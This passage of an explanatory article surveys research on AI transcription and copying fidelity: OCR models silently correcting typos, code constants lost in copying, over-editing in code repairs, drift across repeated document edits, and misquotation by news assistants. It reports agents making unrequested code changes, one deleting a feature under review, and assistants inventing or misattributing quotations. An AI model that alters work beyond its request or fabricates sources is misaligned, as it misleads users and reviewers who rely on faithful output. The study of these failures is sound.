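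Newer models seem to do much better on short typed text. In *DiploMat*, Kawakatsu and Ishiyama (2026) asked ten open models to copy false equations such as 37 × 9 = 533. When the equations were typed, no model changed more than 0.7% of them into true ones. This doesn't show how current models would score on Memo Trap, which uses famous quotations instead of equations. But the same models altered the equations more often when they had to read them from an image.

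### Why images make correction more likely

A model that receives "prbolem" as typed text gets definite tokens, whereas a picture of the word leaves some doubt about each letter. An ideal reader would combine what the image looks like with how likely each text is:

$$P(\text{text} \mid \text{image}) \;\propto\; P(\text{image} \mid \text{text})\; P(\text{text})$$

Suppose "problem" is 10,000 times as likely as "prbolem" in ordinary writing. A model transcribing an image should then write "prbolem" only if that spelling fits the image more than 10,000 times better. Sharp print would easily provide enough evidence, but a faint carbon copy might not, and "problem" would then be the best guess. So correction isn't always a mistake, but people reading the transcript can't tell which words the model guessed.

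DeepSeek-OCR, a 2025 model, compresses a page into a small number of visual tokens, so the image carries little information. It uses the fewest tokens in its "Tiny" mode and more in "Base". In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) replaced all the words on English pages with random letters. Precision fell from 88% to 20% in Tiny mode and from 98% to 62% in Base mode. In a milder test that swapped two letters in some words, the model turned "ayreadl" into "already". PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional system that finds the text and recognises it in separate steps, lost only 4.9 points on the random letters. The older design doesn't guarantee accurate transcription, though. Another system built in separate steps scored under 10% even on normal text because it failed to locate the lines.

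### Corrupted words on clean pages

Liang and colleagues replaced every word, which no real document does. The FaithC4 benchmark, which Lee and colleagues published in July 2026, uses sharply printed pages with a few corrupted words. They took English, Chinese and Korean web text, changed about 5% of the characters on each page, and rendered the results as 1,455 single-page documents. The word "standard" illustrates the three kinds of corruption:

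- scrambling the letters: "sdanartd"
- substituting letters that look similar: "stsndord"
- substituting random letters: "xkpmewqi"

The test covered 15 systems: two traditional OCR programs, five vision-language models specialised in reading documents, and eight general-purpose ones. The prompt for the general models asked for all the text in the image and didn't mention errors. The main measure was how far each system's word error rate rose above its rate on the uncorrupted pages.

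On English pages, the rise was at most 0.72 percentage points for traditional OCR, between 0.10 and 3.42 for the specialised models, and as much as 6.90 for the general ones, although Gemini-3-Flash's was at most 0.23. Lee and colleagues attribute this ordering to the strength of each type of system's language prior, but they didn't measure the priors. The groups also overlap, since the specialised olmOCR-2-7B did worse under scrambling than six of the eight general models. Gemini-3-Flash presumably has a strong prior too, so a strong prior doesn't necessarily cause errors.

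According to the paper, the same ordering holds in Chinese and Korean, but its tables fit that claim poorly. Tesseract, a traditional program, had the largest rise in errors on Korean pages with random letters, and it already got 40% of words wrong on clean Korean pages. In Chinese, the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-4B did not get worse.

A higher word error rate could come from corrected typos or from ordinary misreadings. Lee and colleagues therefore sorted the errors on scrambled English words and counted how often the output was the original, uncorrupted word. The paper describes the resulting percentages, up to 58.6% for olmOCR, as shares of all corrupted words (its text even mentions 65%). They appear to be shares of the errors only, because the categories add up to 100% without including any words that the system copied correctly. Multiplying them by each system's error rate on scrambled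 words gives a rough estimate of how many words it really rewrote:

| System | Type | Errors on scrambled words | Share of those errors that restore the original | Estimated share of scrambled words rewritten | Errors on untouched words: clean page → scrambled page |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tesseract | Traditional | 0.69% | 0% | 0% | 0.40% → 0.57% |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | Specialised | 1.15% | 16.2% | 0.2% | 0.37% → 0.93% |
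| olmOCR-2-7B | Specialised | 4.81% | 58.6% | 2.8% | 0.42% → 3.76% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | General | 0.60% | 0% | 0% | 0.35% → 0.41% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | General | 3.37% | 24.0% | 0.8% | 0.73% → 2.45% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | General | 3.00% | 27.4% | 0.8% | 0.35% → 2.18% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | General | 3.95% | 31.3% | 1.2% | 0.40% → 2.93% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | General | 10.40% | 46.4% | 4.8% | 1.34% → 7.89% |

On this reading, the worst system silently corrected about one scrambled word in twenty, and most corrected around one in a hundred or fewer.

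The last column shows that corrupting some words also made the systems worse at reading the untouched ones. Qwen3-VL-4B had the largest increase in errors among the general models, at 7.3 times, and by the same figures the specialised olmOCR's error rate rose about ninefold. An average English page has 599 words, of which about 44 were scrambled. At its error rates, Qwen3-VL-4B would make roughly 2 errors in the scrambled words and 16 in the untouched ones, compared with 2 on an entire clean page. Most of the rise in word error rate therefore came from misreading untouched words, not from correcting typos.

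Lee and colleagues suggest that rewriting and this wider damage share a mechanism, because systems that rewrite more also tend to make more errors on untouched words. This is only a correlation, and the error counts also include missing words, so a skipped line would look like widespread damage.

Larger models were not reliably less sensitive to corruption. In two families of Qwen models with 0.8 to 30 billion parameters, the larger models generally read clean pages better, but the 2-billion-parameter model was the least sensitive to corruption in both families. The most sensitive model had 0.8 billion parameters in one family and 4 billion in the other.

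### Looking inside one model

To find out where rewriting arises, Lee and colleagues highlighted one word on each of 500 English pages and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read it. The model gave the original word for 4.9% of words with scrambled letters and 6.0% of words with lookalike letters. It never did so for random letters, which leave no recognisable word to restore.

Lee and colleagues then compared the model's internal activity for clean and scrambled versions of the same word. On average, the scrambled word's part of the image received more attention, 2.14 times as much in layer 4 and 1.93 times as much in layer 32 of 36. They conclude that the model detects the corruption and rewrites the word anyway. But these averages include all the scrambled words, most of which the model copied correctly. The quarter of words that contained nearly all the rewrites received slightly less attention than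 the quarters with none, so there is only weak evidence that the model paid more attention to the words it rewrote.

Lee and colleagues also measured how similar the model's internal states were for the clean and scrambled versions of each word. The states were almost identical up to layer 12 and then diverged. Of the 20 rewrites, 19 were in the quarter of words where the final states remained most alike. They infer that rewriting happens when corruption barely changes the model's representation of the word. But the causation could run the other way, because they measured the state at the last token of the input, where the model predicts the first token of its answer. A model that is about to write "problem" will be in much the same state whether the page has "problem" or "prbolem".

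The model restored 8% to 10% of scrambled words with four to six letters, 3% of those with seven, and none of the 138 longer ones. It restored only 20 words in total, so the exact length cutoff is uncertain.

In about 4% of cases the model gave an unrelated word, often a prominent one from elsewhere on the page, such as "robocalls" instead of "coverage" in an article about robocalls. Lee and colleagues think this happens when a word is too corrupted to restore. But the model also gave unrelated answers for 2.8% of the clean words, so it may often have missed the highlighted spot.

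### Same pixels, different transcription

Experiments provide better evidence about cause when they keep the image of a character fixed and change something else. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama assembled their false equations from recorded pen strokes, so they knew which digits the writer had written. Each equation has one wrong digit. A repair is a transcription that changes this digit and makes the equation true, such as "37 × 9 = 333" when the writer wrote "37 × 9 = 533".

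Some repairs will happen by accident, because models misread handwriting. To estimate how many, the experimenters replaced the arithmetic operator with a meaningless triangle and recorded how often each model read a written digit $a$ as $b$, giving a probability $P(a \to b)$. If the writer's digits are $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and the correct ones are $b_1, \dots, b_n$, the chance that a random misreading happens to repair the equation is

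$$q = \frac{P(a_1 \to b_1) \cdots P(a_n \to b_n)}{1 - P(a_1 \to a_1) \cdots P(a_n \to a_n)}.$$

Suppose a model reads each digit correctly 98% of the time and reads a 5 as a 3 in 1% of cases. For the six digits of 37 × 9 = 533, the chance $q$ that a misreading repairs the equation by luck is then about 8%. Adding up $q$ over all of a model's misreadings gives the number of repairs expected by luck. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama attributed the repairs to arithmetic only if the actual number was clearly more than twice this.

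Nine of the ten open models met this criterion on 300 new equations, which each model read three times. They repaired between 2.7% and 8.0% of readings. The test also covered three commercial models from late 2026:

| Model | Repairs | Expected by accident | Ratio (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Luna | 31 | 4.0 | 7.7 (3.7–15.3) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 1.6 | 6.8 (2.1–28.1) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | 2.9 | 3.5 (0.8–7.5) |

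GPT-6.1 Sol made too few errors for a clear result. Sol and Opus, the two stronger readers, repaired only about 1% of readings. Still, both transcribed 94% of true equations exactly, compared with 86% of false ones for Sol and 83% for Opus.

All ten open models could report a handwritten digit correctly when asked only for that digit, but changed the same digit to correct the equation when they transcribed the whole equation. They could evidently read the digit, so a sharper scan might not have helped. Blocking attention to the other numbers in the equation weakened the effect in all seven models that Kawakatsu and Ishiyama tested this way, although on the new equations the reduction was statistically clear in only one.

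When transcribing photographs of real handwritten solutions, the open models replaced a wrong value with a correct one in 7% to 32% of readings. Software that marks homework from such transcriptions would miss those mistakes. The same problem affects spelling, and it predates chatbots. *Show, don't tell* (2026), on feedback for handwritten schoolwork, cites a pupil who wrote "dounut". Recognisers that read whole words output "donut", which hides the mistake, while those that read letter by letter output "clounut", which adds a mistake the pupil didn't make.

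The scene around a word can also lead a model to correct it. Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *When VLMs Trust Context*, generated 781 pictures of misspelled signs in matching scenes, such as "dolphiin" beside a dolphin. They asked 15 models to return only the text inside a red outline. Every model restored the normal spelling on some signs, with rates from 8.5% for a Gemini 3.1 Flash model to 58.5% for InternVL3-38B. GPT-5.5 did so on 19.5% of signs, and on 40.2% after moderate blurring, as expected if the prior has more influence when the evidence is weaker.

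Cheng and colleagues then painted everything outside the outline grey, leaving the sign itself unchanged:

| Model | Signs corrected in the full scene | Signs corrected with the scene greyed out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.0% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.2% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.6% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking | 44.4% | 24.3% |

Removing the scene eliminated at least half of the corrections in three models and nearly half in Qwen. The remaining corrections show that the word's spelling also has an influence. The correction rates are far higher than in FaithC4, partly because the scene conflicts with the spelling in every picture, so they don't predict how often a model would misread ordinary signs.

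### Telling a model not to correct

The cheapest remedy is to ask. Lee and colleagues added a warning to their prompt that the page might contain typos or scrambled words, along with the instruction "do not correct or fix any words". They tested it on two small models:

| Model and prompt | Word error rate on clean pages | Rise when scrambled | Rise with lookalike letters | Rise with random letters |
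| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, plain | 0.29% | 2.04 | 2.05 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, "do not correct" | 0.66% | 1.07 | 1.33 | 1.13 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, plain | 0.25% | 1.48 | 1.63 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, "do not correct" | 0.34% | 1.04 | 1.10 | 0.50 |

The instruction reduced the damage by roughly 30% to 50%, but it also made both models worse on clean pages. Qwen3-VL-4B's total error rate on scrambled pages fell from 2.33% to 1.73%, while its error rate on clean pages more than doubled. The instruction therefore suits documents likely to contain odd spellings, but could add errors to a large batch of clean ones.

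Asking the models to reason as well made little further difference, but this barely tested reasoning, because Qwen3-VL produced no reasoning text and Qwen3.5 produced only empty blocks. The models that Cheng and colleagues tested did write out their reasoning, and it seemed to make their transcriptions less faithful. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL corrected 19.5% of signs in its ordinary version and 37.9% in its "thinking" version. The gap was similar at 32 billion parameters and vanished at 235 billion. The ordinary 8-billion-parameter model copied a sign reading "uher" correctly, while the thinking version wrote out the printed word, then doubts about it, and answered "usher". The prompt hadn't forbidden corrections, so the thinking models may have used their reasoning to work out the intended word instead of copying the printed one.

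### Dictatorship records from Uruguay

Real archives combine poor images with unusual spellings and names. In their July 2026 study of 175 pages from Uruguay's dictatorship, Gardella and colleagues told the general models to preserve the original spelling, not to invent missing text, and to write "[ilegible]" where they couldn't read the page. The models still made corrections. Qwen 3.6, in its reasoning mode, corrected "avejas" but left "permamentes" (for "permanentes") as the typist had written it. A misspelling in the transcript might therefore be original, but a historian can't tell from a correctly spelled word how it was spelled on the page.

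The ranking of systems was nearly the reverse of the one in FaithC4. Qwen 3.6 had a median word error rate of 5.0%, while the lowest among the traditional programs was 22.4%. The pages are noisy black-and-white scans of microfilm, so the main difficulty is making out normal words, which a language prior helps with. In FaithC4, the print is perfect and the words are deliberately abnormal, so a prior mostly reduces accuracy. Neither ranking shows which type of system is better for transcription in general.

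Models with low median error rates also failed badly on occasion. Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode had a median character error rate of 1.72% but a mean of 11.17%, slightly worse than the 10.23% mean of docTR, a traditional program. Some models skipped large parts of a page, and others repeated text endlessly, often after a row of dots.

Where part of a page had no readable text, most of the models wrote plausible words instead of "[ilegible]", and different models wrote different words. The survey *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) requires that a reader be able to verify every element of a transcription from the image, so by its definition this isn't transcription. One specialised model, Surya, corrected less Spanish spelling than the others, but it tended to transcribe unclear Spanish words as English ones. It may have been more faithful to the spelling only because it was worse at predicting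 Spanish text.

Names are especially vulnerable because the context of a sentence shows where a person's name belongs but rarely whose name it is. The wrong names in the Uruguayan study were usually of the right kind, so the sentences still read naturally. Like the missing "not" in the lease, such an error hardly affects the score. Swapping one eight-letter surname for another adds at most 8 character errors, while a 3,000-character page at Qwen's median error rate has about 52.

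Gardella and colleagues give examples of changed names but don't count them, so we can't tell from their study how common they are. For privacy reasons, they also used only models that run locally, which excludes the leading commercial ones. Training can make the problem worse. *Pre-Editorial Normalization for Automatically Transcribed Medieval Manuscripts in Old French and Latin* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Bottaioli and colleagues of digitised birth certificates, in which models trained to transcribe and standardise middle names in one step could invent middle names for people who had none.

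## Copying code and data

A wrong constant in a program is less likely to be noticed than a wrong name in a transcript, because hardly anyone reads through the constants. Some copying errors in code are obvious, such as a missing bracket that stops the program from running, but errors in data usually aren't. If an allowlist (the users or addresses that a system lets in) loses an entry, the program still runs, and the loss goes unnoticed until that user can't log in. If a list of blocked addresses loses an entry, nobody may ever complain. A wrong digit in a sensor's calibration table makes the readings slightly wrong for as long as the program is in use.

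### Long lists of numbers

In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (January 2026), Haque, Gupta and colleagues tested how well models copy numbers into programs. They gave 11 open models, with 3 to 236 billion parameters, lists of decimals such as 56745205.12641613782888039275. One prompt asked for Python code declaring a variable for each number. The other asked for code that adds up the numbers without using lists, so the model still had to write each number as a separate constant. Each model had about 100 attempts per prompt and list length. A run counted as perfect if a program found every number in the code as an exact string.

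| Numbers in the list | Perfect runs | Average share of numbers found | Most numbers found in any run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 41% | 63.5% | 100 |
| 300 | 0% | 15.7% | 269 |
| 500 | 0% | 7.1% | 271 |

Haque and colleagues distinguish partial copies from what they call derailment, where the code contains none of the numbers. Derailment occurred in 45% of runs with 300 numbers and 57% of runs with 500. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did both when given 300 numbers, including 214 of them in its median run and none in a quarter of its runs.

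Haque and colleagues explain the failures mainly as models losing track of which numbers they have already written. The last column of the table suggests another cause, a limit on output length. The best runs of gpt-oss-120b contained 269 of 300 numbers and 271 of 500, and those of gpt-oss-20b contained 265 and 259. A model that lost its place at random should sometimes get further when the list is longer, but the best runs reached only about 270 numbers at both lengths. At three digits per token, each number with its variable name takes roughly 16 tokens, so 270 of them take about 4,300, close to the common limit of 4,096. The researchers also suspect a limit, but they couldn't confirm it because they didn't analyse the raw outputs.

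Compounding errors alone can't explain the collapse either. gpt-oss-120b copied all 100 numbers correctly in each of its roughly 200 runs. At a constant error rate, it would also have copied most lists of 300 perfectly, but it didn't copy any of them perfectly.

The scores for 100 numbers are also odd. Six models never produced a perfect copy, including one with 236 billion parameters, while the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 copied perfectly in 94.5% of runs. The larger models seem unlikely to be that much worse at copying, and may instead have rounded the numbers or written only a few as examples. A program with every number rounded to ten decimals would count as a derailment, although its sum would be almost right. The scoring could also be too lenient, since an exact string search still succeeds if the model adds a minus sign before a number or an extra digit after it.

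Llama 3.3 70B's result may be the most worrying in practice. With 100 numbers, it included 99.67% of them on average, but only 66.5% of its runs were perfect. About a third of its programs were therefore incomplete, typically missing a single number, which a reviewer would be unlikely to notice.

Haque and colleagues tested no closed frontier model. The frontier models that Wen and colleagues tested also failed on many Python lists, but those lists were deliberately repetitive, unlike these random decimals. It remains uncertain how well the best current models copy a long list of unrelated constants.

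### Unrequested changes to existing code

Editing a program is also largely a copying task, because everything outside the requested change should stay as it was. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) inserted one or two small bugs into each of 400 short Python functions, so they knew the smallest possible repair, which changes a single token in half of the functions. They then counted how many tokens each working repair changed beyond that minimum, as a share of the function's length.

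Across 50 combinations of model and settings, the average excess was 0.195, or about a fifth of the function. In one case, the bug was an off-by-one boundary. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks and code to resample a curve. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line repair. Given the same function, other models added a median of between 2 and 60 lines.

Some of these additions are harmless, but others change what the function does. GPT-5.5 sorted the 530 most excessive repairs from five frontier models into overlapping categories. About 64% added checks or fallbacks, 63% solved the task again in a different way, and 35% changed the function's outputs or side effects. Every repair passed its tests, but those in the last group materially altered the function.

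When Zhu and colleagues added "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request, the average excess fell to 0.131 and the share of successful repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points. Models can evidently leave more of the code unchanged than they do by default without sacrificing correctness.

Over-editing is less severe on larger tasks. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined 7,660 successful patches (sets of changes to a program) by 18 models working as coding agents. They undid each block of changes separately, reran the benchmark's tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python projects, 11% of the code blocks in an average agent patch were unneeded, compared with 14% in human developers' patches.

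That comparison depends on how good the tests are, so Goel and colleagues had a model write extra checks of how the seemingly unneeded blocks behaved. For 89% of the agents' blocks, undoing the block changed the program's behaviour, but this figure includes useful code that the tests had missed. In 35.5% of the blocks, the agent's code behaved like the developer's fix, while 44.6% introduced behaviour that the developer's version lacked. After the useful blocks were counted as needed, 7.5% of the agents' code was unneeded, compared with 3% of the developers' code.

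Agents therefore seem to make more unrequested changes than people, though far fewer than the tests on short functions suggest. Those tests needed only tiny repairs, so almost any addition was excessive. Goel and colleagues, however, studied only patches that passed, so their data exclude unrequested changes that broke a test.

The wording of a request can also imply that something needs changing. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents were asked to review and fix five proposed code changes that were already correct. In 25 runs per model, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unnecessary code edits 64% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 100% and Claude Fable 5.1 80%. In its other five runs, Fable deleted the new feature. When the agents also had access to a checking program, which found nothing to fix, they left the code alone in all 75 runs.

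Repairs to documents can go wrong in the same way. *TeXFix-Bench* (2026) tested models on repairing source files that no longer compiled into a finished document. Most successful repairs preserved the text completely, but 13.6% to 18.5% of them, depending on the model, lost or altered a material part of it. Qwen3.7-max repaired the fewest files but preserved the text best in those it repaired, so ranking the models by successful compilation alone would have put the most faithful one last.

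### Moving a function to another file

A developer who moves a function normally cuts it from one file and pastes it into another, but a model may write it out again token by token. The prompt used in *SWE-Refactor* (2026), a benchmark for refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does), requires the model to output the moved code in full. One user of the AI code editor Cursor complained on the company's forum, in *Agent and model consistently misunderstand concept of "moving" code/files*, that the editor rewrites code people have already checked and tested.

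There is little evidence on how often models alter a function when they move it. The review *Software Refactoring Research with Large Language Models* (2026) found only one study that addressed splitting code into separate files, and that study only noted that a few developers had asked ChatGPT to do this. Studies of moving methods between classes have often compared how well tools choose which method to move.

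An imaginary online shop shows what can go wrong. Its file of prices contains this function:

```python
def shipping_fee(total):
    # Orders of 50 or more ship free
    if total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

A developer asks a model to move the function to a new file. The model writes `total > 50` and copies everything else exactly. Customers who spend exactly 50 now pay for shipping. Here is how various checks would turn out:

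| Check | Result with the altered function | Caught? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start the program and call the function | It runs | No |
| Test orders of 20 and 80 | Fees of 5 and 0, as before | No |
| Test an order of 50, using a test from before the move | A fee of 5 instead of 0 | Yes |
| Test an order of 50, using a fee that the model took from the moved code | A fee of 5, as the test expects | No |
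| Run the old and new functions on the same inputs | Different fees for an order of 50 | Only if 50 is among the inputs |
| Compare the text of the two functions | One character missing | Yes |

The tests at 20 and 80 execute every line of the function, so test coverage would be 100%. A new test at 50 is useful only if its author works out the correct fee from the shop's rule or the original code. An agent that writes its tests after the move could easily base the expected fee on the altered code, and the test would then pass only while the error remained.

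Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, asked six older models, including GPT-4o, to simplify or speed up Python programs, then ran the old and new versions on the same 1,000 or 2,000 automatically generated inputs. Depending on the model, 19% to 35% of the rewritten programs behaved differently from the originals. The existing tests missed 22% of these, or about 6% of all the rewritten programs. Simplifying or speeding up code requires changing it, so these rates don't show how often models make mistakes when they only move code.

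Even thousands of inputs can miss a single boundary. Suppose a tester draws 2,000 order totals at random between 0 and 200. If the totals are whole numbers, at least one will almost certainly be 50. If they include cents, there are 20,001 possible totals, and the chance of missing 50.00 every time is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{20{,}001}\right)^{2000} \approx 90\%.$$

A tester who reads the code would simply try 49.99, 50.00 and 50.01.

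Goel and colleagues measured how well ordinary tests catch small errors by inserting 1,962 artificial bugs into code that agents had patched. Existing tests in the same files caught 45.6% of the bugs, tests added by the agents caught 68.1%, and the benchmark's own tests caught 77.1%. If a model changes a boundary condition while moving a function, a project's tests could therefore easily miss the error.

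Comparing the text is more reliable when a function is moved, because the function should be verbatim apart from necessary changes such as new import lines. A rule-based refactoring tool can also move the code, with a guarantee that a language model doesn't offer. According to *Formalizing and Automating Fine-Grained Move Refactorings Across Methods* (2026), such a tool first checks explicit conditions, such as whether the moved statements will still refer to the same data and run the same number of times.

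### Documents edited many times

One altered boundary is easy to repair if someone finds it soon. But when a model edits the same document repeatedly, each edit starts from the previous version, including any errors in it. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville tested this in April 2026 with pairs of instructions that cancel each other out. For example, a model had to split a non-profit's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original accounts.

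Each of the 19 models made ten such round trips per document, or 20 edits. The documents came from 52 fields and were mostly 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long. The models also received related documents that they didn't need. A program for each field scored how well the models preserved the content. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot.

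| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

The programs weight some content more heavily, so these scores are not shares of correct words. Most documents also declined less steadily than the averages suggest. Round trips that lowered the score by at least 10 points accounted for more than 80% of the total loss in the three strongest models. After 20 edits, 38% of Gemini's documents and 55% of GPT-5.4's had at least one such failure. A user could therefore see several clean edits in a row and stop checking just before a serious failure.

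Scores were lower on longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on those of 10,000. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest ones mostly altered it, which is harder to notice because nothing appears to be missing.

Python files were the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models preserving them almost perfectly. A reversible instruction states exactly what should change, while a request to fix a function leaves the model to decide how much of it needs fixing. The Python result therefore suggests that models make unrequested changes to code more because of how they interpret such requests than because they can't copy code.

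Software tools didn't prevent the damage in an experiment by Laban and colleagues. The final scores of four GPT models fell by an average of 6 points when the models had tools for reading and writing files and running code. A program can change one line without rewriting the rest, but even GPT-5.4 wrote files out itself about as often as it edited them by running code. The experiment provides little evidence about products that restrict a model to search-and-replace edits. In Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, the researchers call the benchmark a stress test and caution that the simple set of tools they used doesn't represent production systems, which can check the document between edits.

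## Quotations in assistants' answers and AI-assisted writing

A model editing a document has the source text in its input, but a chatbot asked what a politician said must quote from memory unless its software first retrieves a page to copy from. Readers usually can't tell whether a quotation came from memory or from a page, but the typical errors differ. A model quoting from memory may retain only the gist of a text, whereas one quoting from a page may have been given the wrong page or may reword the right one.

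### Quoting from memory

Models have memorised some books almost word for word. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes giving Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The model then wrote out the entire 304-page book, with a 99.2% match to the reference text. Most of the differences were in formatting or regional spelling. The researchers compared the output with the British edition, but the model wrote American English, with "mom" where the British text has "mum". It had probably memorised the American edition, so many of the apparent errors may be accurate copying. A quotation from memory comes without an edition or page number, so a reader who checks it against one edition can't easily tell a misquotation from a difference between editions.

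The same procedure failed on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, although the novel was in Llama's training data. Given the first few sentences, the model continued in a similar voice and supplied characters' names that weren't in the prompt, but the text was new. Anyone who knew the story but not the wording could mistake the result for a real extract.

Recall often produces something between these extremes, as with the passage from *Orlando* mentioned earlier. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* gives a second example, from *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of continuing a passage exactly, and 14.8% and 6.7% chances of writing two slightly different versions. If the software always picked the most probable token, the model would write an altered version every time. For 1.42% of Wikipedia passages, the open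 model OLMo 2 32B had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of reproducing the text exactly. The share rises to 2.57% if near copies count, so nearly half of these passages reached the threshold only when near copies were included.

The Llama models in these experiments were not chatbots, and the researchers gave them the exact words that come before each passage. Someone who asks a chatbot for Orwell's best line about war provides no such words, which probably makes accurate recall harder.

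### Quoting from a retrieved page

Searching the web should help assistants quote accurately, because the right page contains the exact words. The BBC tested this in December 2024 with ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and the search assistant Perplexity. According to Digital Content Next's *AI assistants error prone when it comes to news* (2025), the BBC gave the assistants access to its website and asked them 100 questions about the news, and its journalists rated the answers. Nieman Lab reported that 13% of the quotations the assistants took from BBC articles differed from the original or did not appear in the cited article.

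The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, then joined the BBC in a larger test. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked the free versions of the four assistants the same 30 questions in May and June 2025. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists evaluated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. The most common cause was sourcing, which had a significant problem in 31% of answers, such as a claim that the cited page didn't support.

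Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which implies a combined rate of roughly 10% for ChatGPT and Perplexity.

The EBU's 12% and the BBC's earlier 13% can't show whether assistants became better at quoting, because the BBC figure is a share of quotations and the EBU figure is a share of answers, some of which contain several quotations. If every answer had three quotations with independent errors, a 12% failure rate for answers would mean a rate of about 4% for individual quotations. The EBU figure also excludes problems that the journalists considered minor. In the BBC's part of the research, the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds, even though the BBC used paid versions of three of the assistants in the first round and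 free ones in the second.

The EBU's examples, some of them translated into English, cover several of the kinds of deviation described earlier:

| Assistant | Original | Assistant's quotation | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | A union leader on "savage pay cuts" with "no mitigation" | "drastic pay reductions", "without any compensation" | Substitution |
| Perplexity | EU membership criteria "are not up for negotiation" | EU membership criteria "remain unmet" | Substitution |
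| Gemini | "c'était pas un « coucou nazi »" | "ce n'est pas un coucou nazi, non, non" | Normalisation and insertion |
| ChatGPT | Justin Trudeau: "It's a very stupid thing to do" | "stupid trade war" | Substitution |
| ChatGPT | "balanced and fair", said by Yulia Svyrydenko | The same words, attributed to Volodymyr Zelensky | Wrong attribution |
| Gemini | Nothing in the cited source | Viktor Orbán as "Putin's bridgehead in the EU" | Fabrication |

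Perplexity materially altered the sentence about membership criteria by turning the European Parliament's statement of principle into a finding that Türkiye falls short. In the French example, from a satirical radio programme, Gemini silently corrected the speaker's grammar. The speaker had left out the "ne" of a negative, as French speakers often do in conversation, and Gemini restored it, changed the tense and added two words. In the Trudeau case, several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, quoting only that one word. ChatGPT probably extended the quotation to include the journalists' own words.

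The American broadcaster NPR complained of the opposite error. It said Perplexity had mixed quotations with paraphrases without quotation marks to separate them, which can amount to plagiarism.

These results don't show what went wrong inside the assistants, because the journalists could compare each answer with the page it cited but couldn't see what text the model had received. An assistant might have retrieved a different page, or only a short search excerpt, and filled in the rest from memory. Gemini had the highest rate of bad quotations and by far the most sourcing problems, which appeared in 72% of its answers compared with 15% to 24% for the others. This is consistent with Gemini often writing without the right page, but doesn't prove that it did.

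More recent evidence also suggests that finding the right page is the harder step. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories over two weeks in February 2026. The best systems answered more than 90% correctly. Over 70% of errors arose because a chatbot retrieved the wrong source or failed to find relevant content. When a chatbot had a correct source, it almost always extracted the correct answer. But the chatbots only had to choose one of five options, so the test doesn't measure whether they would have copied the words exactly.

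The EBU was still citing its October 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). These may therefore be the latest large-scale figures on quotations in chatbots' answers, but the assistants they cover ran on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now several generations old.

### Correct answers that cite the wrong passage

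Even an exact quotation is hard to check if the assistant sends the reader to the wrong place. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem with 1,897 questions about 711 English and Chinese PDFs averaging 41 pages. The model receives the pages as images. It must answer the question and give the coordinates of a box around each paragraph, table or figure that supports the answer.

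Ma and colleagues hid passages one at a time from a strong model to find which ones an answer depends on. If the model could no longer answer correctly, they counted the hidden passage as crucial. A response passes the strict test only if both its answer and its evidence qualify. The answer qualifies if another model, acting as judge, rates it at least 4 out of 5. The evidence qualifies if the judge rates its relevance at least 4 out of 5 or if the boxes cover at least 60% of the crucial passages.

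| Model | Average answer score (out of 100) | Passed the strict test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5% |
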